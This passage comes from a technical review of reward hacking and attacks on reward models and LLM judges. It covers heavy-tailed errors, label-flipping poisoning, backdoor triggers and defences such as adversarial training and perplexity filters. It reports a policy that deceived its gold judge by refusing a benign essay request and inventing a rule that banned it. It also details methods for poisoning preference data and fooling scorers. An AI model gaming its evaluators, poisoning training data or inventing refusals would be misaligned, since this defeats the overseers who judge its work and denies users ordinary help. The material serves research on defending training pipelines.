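To test the prediction, they trained scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They found the best gold score each scorer could achieve by choosing from up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest scorer, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the square root is hard to confirm. Either way,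 the returns from adding comparisons are small. Going from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

The researchers tested best-of-n selection and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates reinforcement learning, but they did not train a policy. Their theorem puts an upper limit on how much quality can improve but does not predict how far it will fall if optimisation continues.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

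In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty like the drift penalty described earlier worked like stopping training early, although such a penalty ought to help stop quality from falling. At any given KL divergence, the penalised policy scored higher on the small scorer but no better on the gold judge. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely if the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Some people are many thousands of times richer than average, but no adult is ten times the average height, because wealth has a heavy tail and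 height has a light one.

The proof constructs a policy that almost always behaves like the starting model but occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score. Choose a high threshold t, and raise the chance of an answer that scores above t to 1/t. Those answers score at least t, so they add roughly one point or more to the average. The cost in KL divergence is approximately

(1/t) × log[(1/t) / P(score > t)]

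With an exponential tail, P(score > t) = e^(−t), the logarithm grows about as fast as t, so the cost approaches 1. With a heavy tail such as P(score > t) = 1/t³, the logarithm is only 2 log t, so dividing it by t gives a cost that approaches zero. The table gives the exact cost of this change.

| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL divergence, exponential tail | KL divergence, heavy tail |
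|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 answer in 10 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1 answer in 100 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 1 answer in 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Replacing 1/t with c/t raises the average reward by about c points instead of one, and for any fixed c the policy's distance from the starting model still shrinks to zero as t increases. A policy can therefore reach an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. If true quality has a light tail, such a small change cannot improve it much, so nearly all the extra reward comes from error. The result also applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and a policy can give that text any probability by adjusting the probability of each token.

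The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. A policy normally learns from answers it has sampled, and the starting model in the last row of the table would exceed the threshold only once in a billion answers. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence.

A different penalty would discourage this trick. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so rare but extreme changes add little to it. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average ratio. For the heavy-tailed policy in the last row, it is 6.9, while the KL divergence is 0.01. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting a Rényi divergence keeps the reward finite for a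 broad class of heavy tails. In the paper's experiments, which included rewards deliberately made heavy-tailed, the scorer and the gold judge agreed better than under a KL penalty.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two older reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each model scored 30,000 random token sequences, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but random tokens do not represent the text of a real starting policy well.

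Sampling reveals little about the rarest scores, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a faster version of GCG. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's text, but it was very unlikely under the chatbot, with a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35, as much as choosing the best of 1.7 million answers. Its average reward would rise by only 0.01 × (2.24 − 0.33), or 0.019, though the paper gives 0.026. This suggests that the KL penalty would easily keep a policy from producing such text.

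The much higher scores that TOMPA's gibberish earned in 2026 don't overturn this conclusion. If its tokens were about as improbable as those in the earlier search, with a log-probability of about −10 each, a 2,048-token string would have a log-probability near −20,000. Producing such strings 1% of the time would add about 200 to the KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than a point. High-scoring gibberish is a danger mainly when nothing keeps the policy near ordinary language, and TOMPA had removed the KL penalty.

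Optimisation can fail even when errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues proved that if error and quality both have light tails and are independent, weakening the penalty raises quality without limit. But real errors depend on quality, because the features that fool a scorer can also make an answer worse. In one of their examples, quality is normally distributed, and only answers of middling quality (between −1 and 1) have errors. Selecting ever higher scores then mostly finds middling answers with large errors, and quality levels off. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but it should be 1, because selection still favours the best of the middling answers.) Kwa and colleagues think this dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though reward models seem to have light tails.

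Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, also argue that best-of-n is risky when the scores have a heavy tail, and estimate the tail separately for each prompt. But in their paper, scores run from 0 to 1 and a heavy tail means that many answers score near the maximum. Their results therefore don't show that real reward models have the extreme errors that the theorem requires.

### Policies trained on reasoning judges

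Scores with a fixed maximum cannot have heavy tails in the theorem's sense, so any reward hacking they allow must have another cause. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used judges that grade answers from 0 to 9 to train policies. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 grades from the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b.

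Some of these judges learned to grade immediately. Others learned to reason first, by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning (distillation) and then practising with rewards for accurate grades. The researchers used the judges to train three small policies, including Llama-3.1-8B, for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge then graded the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Every policy trained on a judge without reasoning ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum grade from their own judge while the gold judge's grades fell. Larger judges delayed the decline and raised the peak, as in the 2022 experiments. None of the four KL penalty strengths tried with the 14-billion-parameter judge prevented the hacking, and heavy tails can't explain that failure.

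Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters seemed to avoid the problem. Their gold grades increased slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. By step 1,000, the training judge had graded at least a million answers.

When the researchers read the Llama policy's outputs, they found that it had learned to deceive the gold judge as well. When asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, it refused and claimed that platform rules forbade essays. It then marked the end of its response, praised the refusal and invented a rule that banned this exact request. The gold judge treated the rule as real and gave the refusal a 9. The policy used this strategy consistently in the 100 or so outputs the researchers inspected. The judge's instructions already said to give a very poor grade to text crafted to score well, and rewriting them to target this pattern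 didn't help.

The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a reference model. The table shows selected scores, adjusted for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on an absolute-scoring reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
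| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

On both sets, GPT-4.1 rated answers from the policy trained on pairwise comparisons above GPT-4.1's own. That policy added invented requirements to the user's request and met them, so GPT-4.1 tended to mark down the rival answer for missing them. The policies built on the other two models did not do as well on this benchmark, so the deception was not certain to succeed.

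### What the reasoning judges needed

The reasoning judges produced policies that the gold judge graded higher, but only because those policies deceived it. This result also depended on how the researchers had trained the judges. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers, where 100 is perfect, and what happened in training.

| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' grades from the gold judge |
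|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after an early rise |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Showed similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Showed similar reward hacking |
| 8B, distilled, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 79.9 | Showed reward hacking |
| 8B, distilled, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but below the full-length judge on average |
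| 8B, distilled, about 980 tokens | 89.3 | Rose to very high levels |
| 4B, distilled, full-length reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to very high levels |

How often a judge agreed with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict how well the gold judge would grade the policies trained on it. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge less often than the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, but policies trained on the smaller judge earned far higher grades from the gold judge. Size still mattered among the reasoning judges, since policies trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter one eventually got worse.

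Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential. One possible reason is that distillation copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards, so tricks that a policy learned against the copy would also work on the gold judge. Policies trained without distillation found tricks that worked only on their own judge. This would explain why the gold judge caught only the second group's tricks, but GPT-4.1's errors suggest that the weakness is also more widespread.

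### Does resisting attacks mean resisting training?

According to Zhang and colleagues, reward hacking mostly stays within readable text, so a scorer could have a serious weakness to gibberish that normal training never reaches. A scorer can also resist adversarial attacks but still be exploited in training. In tests by Tiwari and colleagues, the process reward model that best resisted optimised tokens gave full marks to a policy that solved nothing.

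Making a scorer harder to attack can still help in training. Bukharin and colleagues and Tamber and colleagues both report that adversarially trained reward models produce better policies. In Tamber and colleagues' study, the most heavily defended model predicted ordinary preferences less well than the undefended one, but an LLM judge preferred the policies trained with it, and those policies drifted less from the starting model. Resistance to attack therefore measured something useful that ordinary accuracy missed. The judge's preference is weaker evidence than the smaller drift, because a policy can learn to fool the judge too.

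Accuracy on ordinary answers also has a mixed record of predicting how optimisation will turn out. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which compared 113 reward models, found that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicted results in best-of-n selection. For reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the policy and the reward model came from the same family of models. Best-of-n can only choose among answers that the starting model already writes, so a test on ordinary answers covers most of what it will find. A long training run can produce answers that no such test contains. Researchers have put too few reward models through both attacks and training to show which attacks best predict how training will turn out.

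## When does corrupting the preference data work?

An attacker who can change the training data can add new mistakes to a scorer, whereas the attacks described so far exploit mistakes it already makes. In label flipping, the attacker reverses some of the recorded choices between answers so that the trained scorer promotes or demotes a particular outcome. This can take very few flips if many pairs in the dataset resemble that outcome, but on some datasets even reversing 10% of the labels works only about half the time.

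### Choosing which labels to flip

In the 2024 poisoning study by Wu and colleagues, an attacker who wants to promote an outcome c tries to maximise

P(R(c) ≥ R(x))

Here R is the reward model trained on the altered data, and x is an outcome drawn at random. To demote c, the attacker minimises the same probability. Checking each set of flips directly would require training a new reward model, so the researchers developed two kinds of shortcut.

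The gradient-based method treats each label as a number that can change gradually, and estimates how a small change would affect the trained weights:

change in weights ≈ −H⁻¹ × change in the loss gradient

The method estimates how flipping a label would change the model's weights, and how the new weights would change the target's score relative to the average. It then flips the labels with the largest estimated effects. The calculation uses the Hessian matrix, H, which describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it would have 49 billion billion entries. With images and text, the researchers had to compress the inputs and run the calculation on a small stand-in network.

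The distance-based method is much simpler. To promote a target, it flips the pairs whose losing outcome is most similar to the target, so that outcomes like the target now win. To demote a target, it flips the pairs whose winning outcome is most similar to it. It can measure similarity using the raw inputs, a clean model's internal representation of them, or the clean model's scores.

The table shows results for promoting the outcome that a cleanly trained model scored lowest, which should be the hardest one to promote.

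| Data | Labels flipped | Success rate of the best attack | More effective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots | 10% | About 90% on one task, just over 50% on two others | Gradient-based |
| Atari games | 5% | Nearly 50% | Little difference |
| Product recommendations | 5% | 100% | Distance-based |
| Chatbot answers | 0.3% | 100% | Only distance-based tested |

The best method also depended on the type of reward model. For product recommendations, the distance-based attack worked better against a neural network, but the gradient-based attack worked slightly better against a linear model. The linear model was harder to corrupt, and the attacker had to flip 10% of the preference labels to reach a 100% success rate.

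The number of corrupted labels differs less between datasets than the percentages do. The chatbot dataset had about 30,000 pairs of answers, so 0.3% is roughly 90 labels. The 5% for recommendations is 225 labels, and the 10% for each robot task is at most 125.

### Why so few flips worked on text

The chatbot experiment used LLaMA-7B, a now outdated model from 2023, and a dataset recording which of two answers was less harmful. Promotion and demotion both reached 100% success with 0.3% of the labels flipped, and accuracy on ordinary pairs barely changed. The researchers ran this experiment only once because of its cost, and the others five times.

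The paper attributes the result largely to repetition. The dataset draws on a limited set of prompts and answers, so many of its pairs contain identical text. If a target answer appears in 60 of the 30,000 pairs, the attacker can reverse every comparison involving it by flipping those 60 labels, or 0.2% of the total. A more varied dataset might require many more flips, but the study did not vary the amount of repetition.

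The corrupted reward models also affected the policies trained on them. Without an attack, a policy gave a randomly chosen target answer less than 1% of the time. That rose to 93% with 1% of the labels flipped and 99% with 5%. The researchers do not report results for a policy trained with 0.3% of the labels flipped.

A real annotator would find the attack harder than these figures suggest. The 0.3% attack picks the most useful pairs from the whole dataset, but annotators can corrupt only the pairs they label. Wu and colleagues point out that only 70 people labelled the larger collection behind their dataset, so four malicious annotators could corrupt nearly 6% of it. If the developer assigned pairs at random, however, those four would see only about five of any particular 90 pairs. The attack's success fell fairly slowly when the attacker knew only part of the data, but the researchers tested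 this on robots and games, not on text.

### How many flips are necessary?

An attacker can sometimes get the same reward model with fewer flips. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* analyses a reward model that describes each answer with n fixed features and learns one weight for each. Let Δφ_i be the difference between the two answers' features in pair i, and θ_i the probability that annotators prefer the first answer. Once training has reached the lowest possible loss,

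Σ P_i Δφ_i = Σ θ_i Δφ_i

where P_i is the model's own predicted probability for pair i. The labels affect the result only through the sum on the right, so two sets of labels with the same sum produce the same reward model.

Suppose there is one feature, and an attack flips three labels on pairs whose answers differ by 1. Flipping one label on a pair that differs by 3 in the same direction changes the sum by the same amount, with a third as many flips. With n features, the attacker has to match n sums and can choose among N labels. The attacker therefore saves the most flips when N is much larger than n. In experiments on artificial data, the savings appeared once N was about five times n.

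The researchers then used their method to reduce the number of flips in an existing attack, which flips 5% of labels to make a chatbot's answers longer. They trained the chatbots with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

| Dataset and model | Pairs per feature | Flips saved | Increase in answer length, before and after the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% → 37% |
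| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% → 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% → 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% → 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% → 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% → 27% |

The method saved more flips when there were more training pairs per feature, as the theory predicts. On a third dataset, which had fewer training pairs than the models had features, it saved none. Using fewer flips also sometimes weakened the attack. With Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, the attack used 30% fewer flips but lost half its effect. The paper doesn't compare this with leaving out 30% of the original flips, which might have worked just as well.

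Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) proved in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that some attacks need a minimum number of flips. An honest label and a flipped one push on the same pair's scores with strengths that always add up to 1 (0.18 and 0.82 in the earlier example). In the paper's DPO model, each flip therefore shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, βΔφ_i, where β controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point.

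To make training settle on a target policy, the flips must cancel g, the gradient that the honest data would produce at that policy. No answer's feature vector is longer than 1, so a single flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β, and

number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

If g has a length of 40 and β is 0.1, the attacker must flip at least 200 labels.

The similarity of the pairs matters too. If s is the largest shift from any one flip, an attacker with K flips cannot reach the target exactly when

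‖g‖² > s²(K + μK(K − 1))

Here μ is 0 if the shifts from different pairs all point in unrelated directions, and 1 if any two lie along the same line. The combined shift from 100 flips is at most 10s when μ is 0 and 100s when μ is 1. This fits Wu and colleagues' explanation that repeated answers let an attack succeed with fewer flips. However, a single duplicated comparison sets μ to 1, which limits the formula's practical use.

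Yang and colleagues tested their attacks on problems they had built to have a solution. With seven flips hidden among 50 pairs, both search methods found all seven. This result shows that the searches can work, but not how many flips an arbitrary target would take.

### Do the assumptions hold for large language models?

Yang and colleagues' guarantees assume that the reward model is linear in fixed features, which is only approximately true in practice. A reward model's last layer is linear, but developers usually train the layers beneath it as well, so the features change during training. Yang and colleagues show that in a neural network, the effect of flipping a preference label generally depends on the current weights, so their guarantees no longer apply. In ordinary RLHF, developers also use the corrupted reward model to train a policy, and the theory does not cover that step.

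Trainable features could let an attacker succeed with far fewer label flips. With fixed features, a richer set never lowers the minimum number of flips. If training can also reshape the features, *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* shows that in the worst case the attacker has to match only one sum instead of n. But several reward models may then fit the altered data equally well, and training could settle on one the attacker did not want. The DPO experiments in the table above trained the whole model, which suggests that calculations based on the initial features are still a useful guide.

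Both analyses also assume that the attacker knows the features and the dataset. This is plausible when a developer starts from a public model and uses public data. An annotator working on a private dataset would not fully know either.

### Why filters miss flipped labels

Wu and colleagues tested four defences borrowed from other areas of machine learning. Spectral filtering and Meta-Sift try to remove anomalous pairs. Loss filtering trains a model, discards the pairs the model fits worst, and retrains. ALIBI adds random noise to the labels and corrects for it statistically.

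On chatbot answers, spectral filtering, loss filtering and ALIBI all had little effect, even with only 0.3% of the labels flipped. (Meta-Sift required too much computation to run.) ALIBI was more useful on recommendation data, where it lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion with 10% of the labels flipped. Filters likely fail in part because the answers in a flipped pair are normal. If the attacker flips nearly every label around the target, the model may also learn the false pattern so well that loss filtering finds nothing unusual.

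Another defence is to remove the pairs that would do the most damage if their labels had been flipped, whether or not those labels look wrong. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) tested this in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, using a simple linear policy and a deliberately severe attack that flipped 48,000 of 160,000 labels. When the flips targeted the most influential pairs, removing those pairs lowered the KL divergence between the clean and attacked policies from 0.155 to 0.018. When the flips were instead chosen to steer the model towards a particular policy, removal lowered the divergence only from 0.130 to 0.118. Both of these last two figures come from training that also penalised moving away from the starting weights. With fewer flips, losing good data could do more harm than the attack.

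### Backdoors

A backdoor makes a scorer misjudge text only when a trigger is present, such as a rare word or a particular writing style. Ordinary tests can miss it because they don't contain the trigger. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built backdoors into LLM judges by altering 10% of the examples used to fine-tune them. The main judge, based on Mistral-7B, now an old model, graded answers out of five. The attacker also trained a chatbot to include the trigger in every answer. The table shows how often the judge gave that chatbot the top grade before and after the attack.

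| What the attacker controls | Rare word | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text of some examples | 0% → 1.3% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Text and grades, on a random subset | 0% → 25.0% | 13.8% → 85.0% | 0% → 10.0% |
| Text, grades and choice of examples | 0% → 93.8% | 5.0% → 62.5% | 5.0% → 87.5% |

Attackers who controlled only the text achieved almost nothing. They put triggers only in answers that already had top grades, so quality could account for those grades and training gave the judge little pressure to learn the trigger. An attacker with full control instead picked answers with lower grades, added the trigger and changed every grade to the maximum, so only the trigger could account for the high grades. More control usually helped, but the writing-style trigger worked better when added to a random subset than to examples the attacker chose.

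When the attacker had full control and used a rare word as the trigger, altering 1% of the examples raised the average grade from 1.4 to 4.6. The judge gave the top grade 81.2% of the time according to the paper's detailed results, but 76.4% according to its introduction. Tong and colleagues do not report how well altering 1% works for an annotator who can't choose the examples. According to *GREAT* (2025), earlier attacks on RLHF needed 1–5% of the data.

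A judge that compared answers was vulnerable too, but the backdoor was harder to hide. An attacker with full control raised their win rate from 22.5% to 95.0%, but the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers fell from 78.8% to 53.8%, close to guessing. A routine accuracy check would probably reveal this drop, although Tong and colleagues call it slight. An attacker who could change labels only on a random subset gained nothing (the win rate was 27.5% before and 25.0% after).

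A backdoor trigger can be in the prompt instead of the answer. The backdoored reward model in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* works this way, so the trigger is the same for both answers and their text doesn't change.

### Corrupting the data or attacking the finished scorer

Al Masoud and colleagues separate attacks that corrupt a judge during training from those that manipulate it in use. Manipulating a trained judge requires finding text that works on it. An attacker who flips labels may never need to query the judge, but has to get access to the right labels before training. A backdoor attacker needs access at both stages, to corrupt the training data and later insert the trigger, but doesn't have to search for text that works.

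Label flipping and TOMPA's attack depend on the training data in almost opposite ways. Label flipping is most effective where the dataset has many examples like the target, because each flip then reinforces the others. TOMPA got high scores with gibberish that was far from anything the reward model had learned to judge. Adding varied, honestly labeled examples might therefore make flipping harder without removing the reward model's mistakes on gibberish.

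Training a new scorer may defeat text that was optimised against the old one, as the weak transfer between some reward models suggests. But corrupted labels stay in the dataset, so a new scorer trained on the same data is likely to have the same problem.

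## Which defences make attacks fail?

Training a reward model on examples of an attack can stop that attack, but it usually does much less against other kinds. Filters that look for strange text catch gibberish but not fluent attacks. Averaging several reward models cancels only the errors that the models don't share.

### Training on altered answers

To test how well such training generalizes, Tamber and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter reward model with five methods separately, and once more with four of them combined. They then ran new attacks on each version.

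Three of the methods make one change to an answer y during training (a crude edit, a gradient-guided token swap or an inserted sentence). They penalise the model if the changed answer y′ scores higher than the original:

penalty = w × max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))²

The weight w sets the strength of the training. A change that raises an answer's score from 0.5 to 2.5 adds 4w to the loss, while one that lowers the score adds nothing.

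Projected gradient descent (PGD) alters the vectors inside the model instead of the text. It adds a small random change to every token's vector, then uses the gradient to shift that change in the direction that raises the training loss fastest. The altered vectors must stay within a distance ε of the originals, and the model trains on both the clean and altered vectors. The fifth method, paraphrase training as in *reWordBench*, helped so little that the researchers left it out of the combination.

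The table shows how often each attack succeeded, with the average number of editing rounds in brackets. All rows but the last use a medium strength, which the researchers chose because it best predicted ordinary preferences. The last row uses the strongest setting they tested for that method.

| Trained on | Crude edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps proposed by a language model | Unrelated sentence |
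|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Crude edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
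| Combination | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |
| Gradient-guided swaps, strong | 30.3% (403) | 42.0% (382) | 89.7% (140) | 1.04% |

Training on gradient-guided swaps protected the model against crude edits almost as well as training on crude edits did. Both attacks leave garbled text, so either kind of training may teach the model that garbling shouldn't raise a score. Training on PGD protected the model less, perhaps because PGD moves the vectors much less than replacing a token does.

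The combined training included crude edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences, but not swaps proposed by a language model. Those swaps are therefore the best test of whether the training protects against attacks it didn't include, and they still succeeded 97.0% of the time. Some of them may have improved the answer, so the attack's true success rate could be lower.

### Success rates and editing rounds

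The defence slowed attacks that used the language model's swaps but rarely stopped them. The success rate fell from 99.3% to 97.0%, a difference of seven of the 300 answers under attack. The average number of rounds rose from 49 to 83, partly because each failure counts as 512 rounds. Among successful attacks only, the average rose by roughly half, from about 45 rounds to about 70.

Each round scores 256 candidate texts, so the full averages correspond to about 12,000 scores before the defence and 21,000 after it. The increase matters to an attacker who pays for each query or wants to avoid notice. A success rate doesn't show this extra effort, because the rate depends on where the researchers stop the search.

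The 0.03% rate for inserted sentences counts any rise in a good answer's score, so it can't be compared with the other rates to show that inserted text is now the weakest threat. An attacker could also try many sentences. If each try were independent, 100 tries would succeed at least once about 90% of the time against the undefended model and 3% of the time against the combined one. Searching for the most effective sentence might work better, but the study didn't test this.

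Tamber and colleagues conclude that combining methods typically gives the strongest protection. This is true at medium strength, though the combination leads the best single method by only about four points on the two attacks that produce garbled text. Strong training on gradient-guided swaps protected better than the medium-strength combination against all three editing attacks, and the resulting model still predicted held-out preferences slightly better than the undefended model. The combination's clear advantage is against inserted sentences. The study has no attack results for a full-strength combination, which might give the best protection.

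Training on more ordinary data can provide similar protection. Skywork's 3-billion-parameter reward model, which learned from far more preference pairs, resisted crude edits and gradient-guided swaps about as well as the combined model. The language model's swaps took 180 rounds instead of 83. But Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model was much easier to fool, so more data isn't a dependable defence either.

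### The same training on search models

A repeat of the experiment tested two kinds of search model, retrievers and rerankers. A retriever picks candidate passages from a large collection, and a reranker reads the query together with each candidate and ranks the candidates. An editing attack succeeded if it moved an irrelevant passage to first place.

Combined training did little to protect the retriever. Gradient-guided swaps succeeded every time both before and after it, and the average number of rounds they took rose only from 16 to 24. The rate at which inserted sentences raised a relevant passage's score fell from 31.2% to 10.4%. On the reranker, that rate fell from 21.1% to 0.32%, but crude edits still succeeded 80.8% of the time, down from 94.2%.

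As a side effect, training on inserted content made the reward model harder to fool with every kind of edit but made the reranker slightly easier to fool. Gradient-guided swaps on the reranker went from 97.9% success in 62 rounds to 100% in 52. A developer therefore can't assume that a defence will work the same way on a new type of scorer.

### Retraining on Adv-RM's answers

Adv-RM trains a policy to search for a reward model's worst mistakes, which random edits don't expose. Bukharin and colleagues turned the policy's successful attacks into training data. Each new pair consisted of an ordinary answer with an above-average score, marked as chosen, and an attack, marked as rejected, so nobody had to label the pairs by hand. They added about 1,000 pairs to the original dataset, trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked that model, and repeated the process.

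After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. DeepSeek-R1 supplied the gold judgement for this test, and it had missed some successes that people caught in the earlier attacks, so it may have missed a few here too. Policy training gave independent evidence that the new reward model was better, since policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary one. In the synthetic experiment, however, the best quality a policy reached rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that quality didn't collapse afterwards.

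Policies did best when the reward model had trained on around 1,000 attack examples, and did worse when it had trained on more. The researchers suspect that the examples are too alike, so a model trained on many of them overfits to a few tricks.

Bukharin and colleagues didn't try a different attack on the retrained models, so their results don't show whether one would still succeed. Because Adv-RM relies on a second scorer, a failed attack could also mean that both scorers share the same weakness.

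Evidence from other scorers suggests that a sufficiently different attack would often still succeed. In Tamber and colleagues' study, the strongest training on crude edits cut their success rate to 29.7%, but the language model's swaps still worked 95.0% of the time. *AdvJudge-Zero* found that the effect of retraining varies between LLM judges. Retraining a Llama-based judge on attack tokens reduced its false positive rate on those tokens from 99% to zero. On tokens found with other model families, the rate was 30% before retraining and 32% after, though more varied training examples lowered it to 10%. The same simple retraining cut a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge's rate on unfamiliar tokens from 98% to 0.4%. The near-zero rates of Zhao and colleagues' retrained judges on ten known empty answers therefore don't establish how those judges would handle new ones.

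### Filtering out strange text

Another approach leaves the scorer alone and rejects suspicious text before scoring it. The usual filter measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(average of −log P(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity filter flags text whose perplexity is above a threshold. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Attacks that search through tokens without regard to fluency tend to produce improbable text, which has high perplexity, so the filter can flag it.

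Raina and colleagues tried this in 2024 on their universal phrases, using Mistral 7B to measure perplexity. Half the test texts contained a phrase and half were clean. They reported the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that contained an attack) with recall (the share of attacked texts that the filter flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best F1 scores for the eight phrases ranged from about 0.70 to 0.82. (One printed score, 0.817, should be 0.742 given its precision and recall.) The researchers call the filter fairly effective, but flagging every text would have scored 0.67. The figures imply that the filter flagged about 85% of clean texts for the phrase that was hardest to detect and about 23% for the easiest. If only one text in 100 contained an attack, even the filter for the easiest phrase would raise about 27 false alarms for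 each attack it caught.

One problem is that a few odd words hardly change a long text's average −log P. Suppose a 200-token answer averages 3, except for five inserted tokens that average 12. The overall average rises only to about 3.2, but the average over a ten-token window containing all five is 7.5. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) used a filter with a ten-token sliding window. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of clean answers, and it missed only 4% of answers containing one of Raina and colleagues' phrases.

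The same perplexity filter caught only 10% of the attacks designed by Alazraki and colleagues, not far above its rate of false alarms. They trained a small model to write instructions for a chatbot and rewarded it with the judge's grade for the chatbot's answer. The judge saw only the answer, not the instructions. The answer was in the chatbot's usual fluent style, so the filter had nothing unusual to detect. Human annotators did no better, suspecting 14% of these answers and 12% of those the chatbot gave without the instructions.

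The gain in score was modest and did not reflect better answers. For one chatbot, the judge's average grade rose from 7.29 to 7.93 out of ten, while blinded human raters gave the two sets of answers 6.22 and 6.24. On maths and reasoning questions, the attacked chatbots were right slightly less often (44.2% against 45.9%). The researchers suspect that the judge gave higher grades because the answers had a tidier layout.

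### What filters and prompts cost an LLM judge

A perplexity filter can also reject a lot of harmless text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a security report on Google's assistant, gives code, web addresses and mathematics as examples of text with naturally high perplexity. The report found that the filter worked extremely well on unreadable attacks hidden in emails and poorly on readable ones.

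Li and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off for eight defences for judges that grade translations. The table's last column shows the share of harmless texts that each filter let through or, for the other defences, how well they preserved the judge's normal scores.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Normal judging preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 100% |
| Perplexity of the whole text | 27.7% | 43.3% |
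| Perplexity in a sliding window | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Asking a language model to spot attacks | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Splitting words into different tokens | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Marking where the text begins and ends | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Repeating the instructions after the text | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| Adding a warning to the instructions | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Separating instructions from text and removing special markers | 59.8% | 84.1% |

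(The last defence had its own baseline of 66.3%, so it helped a little.)

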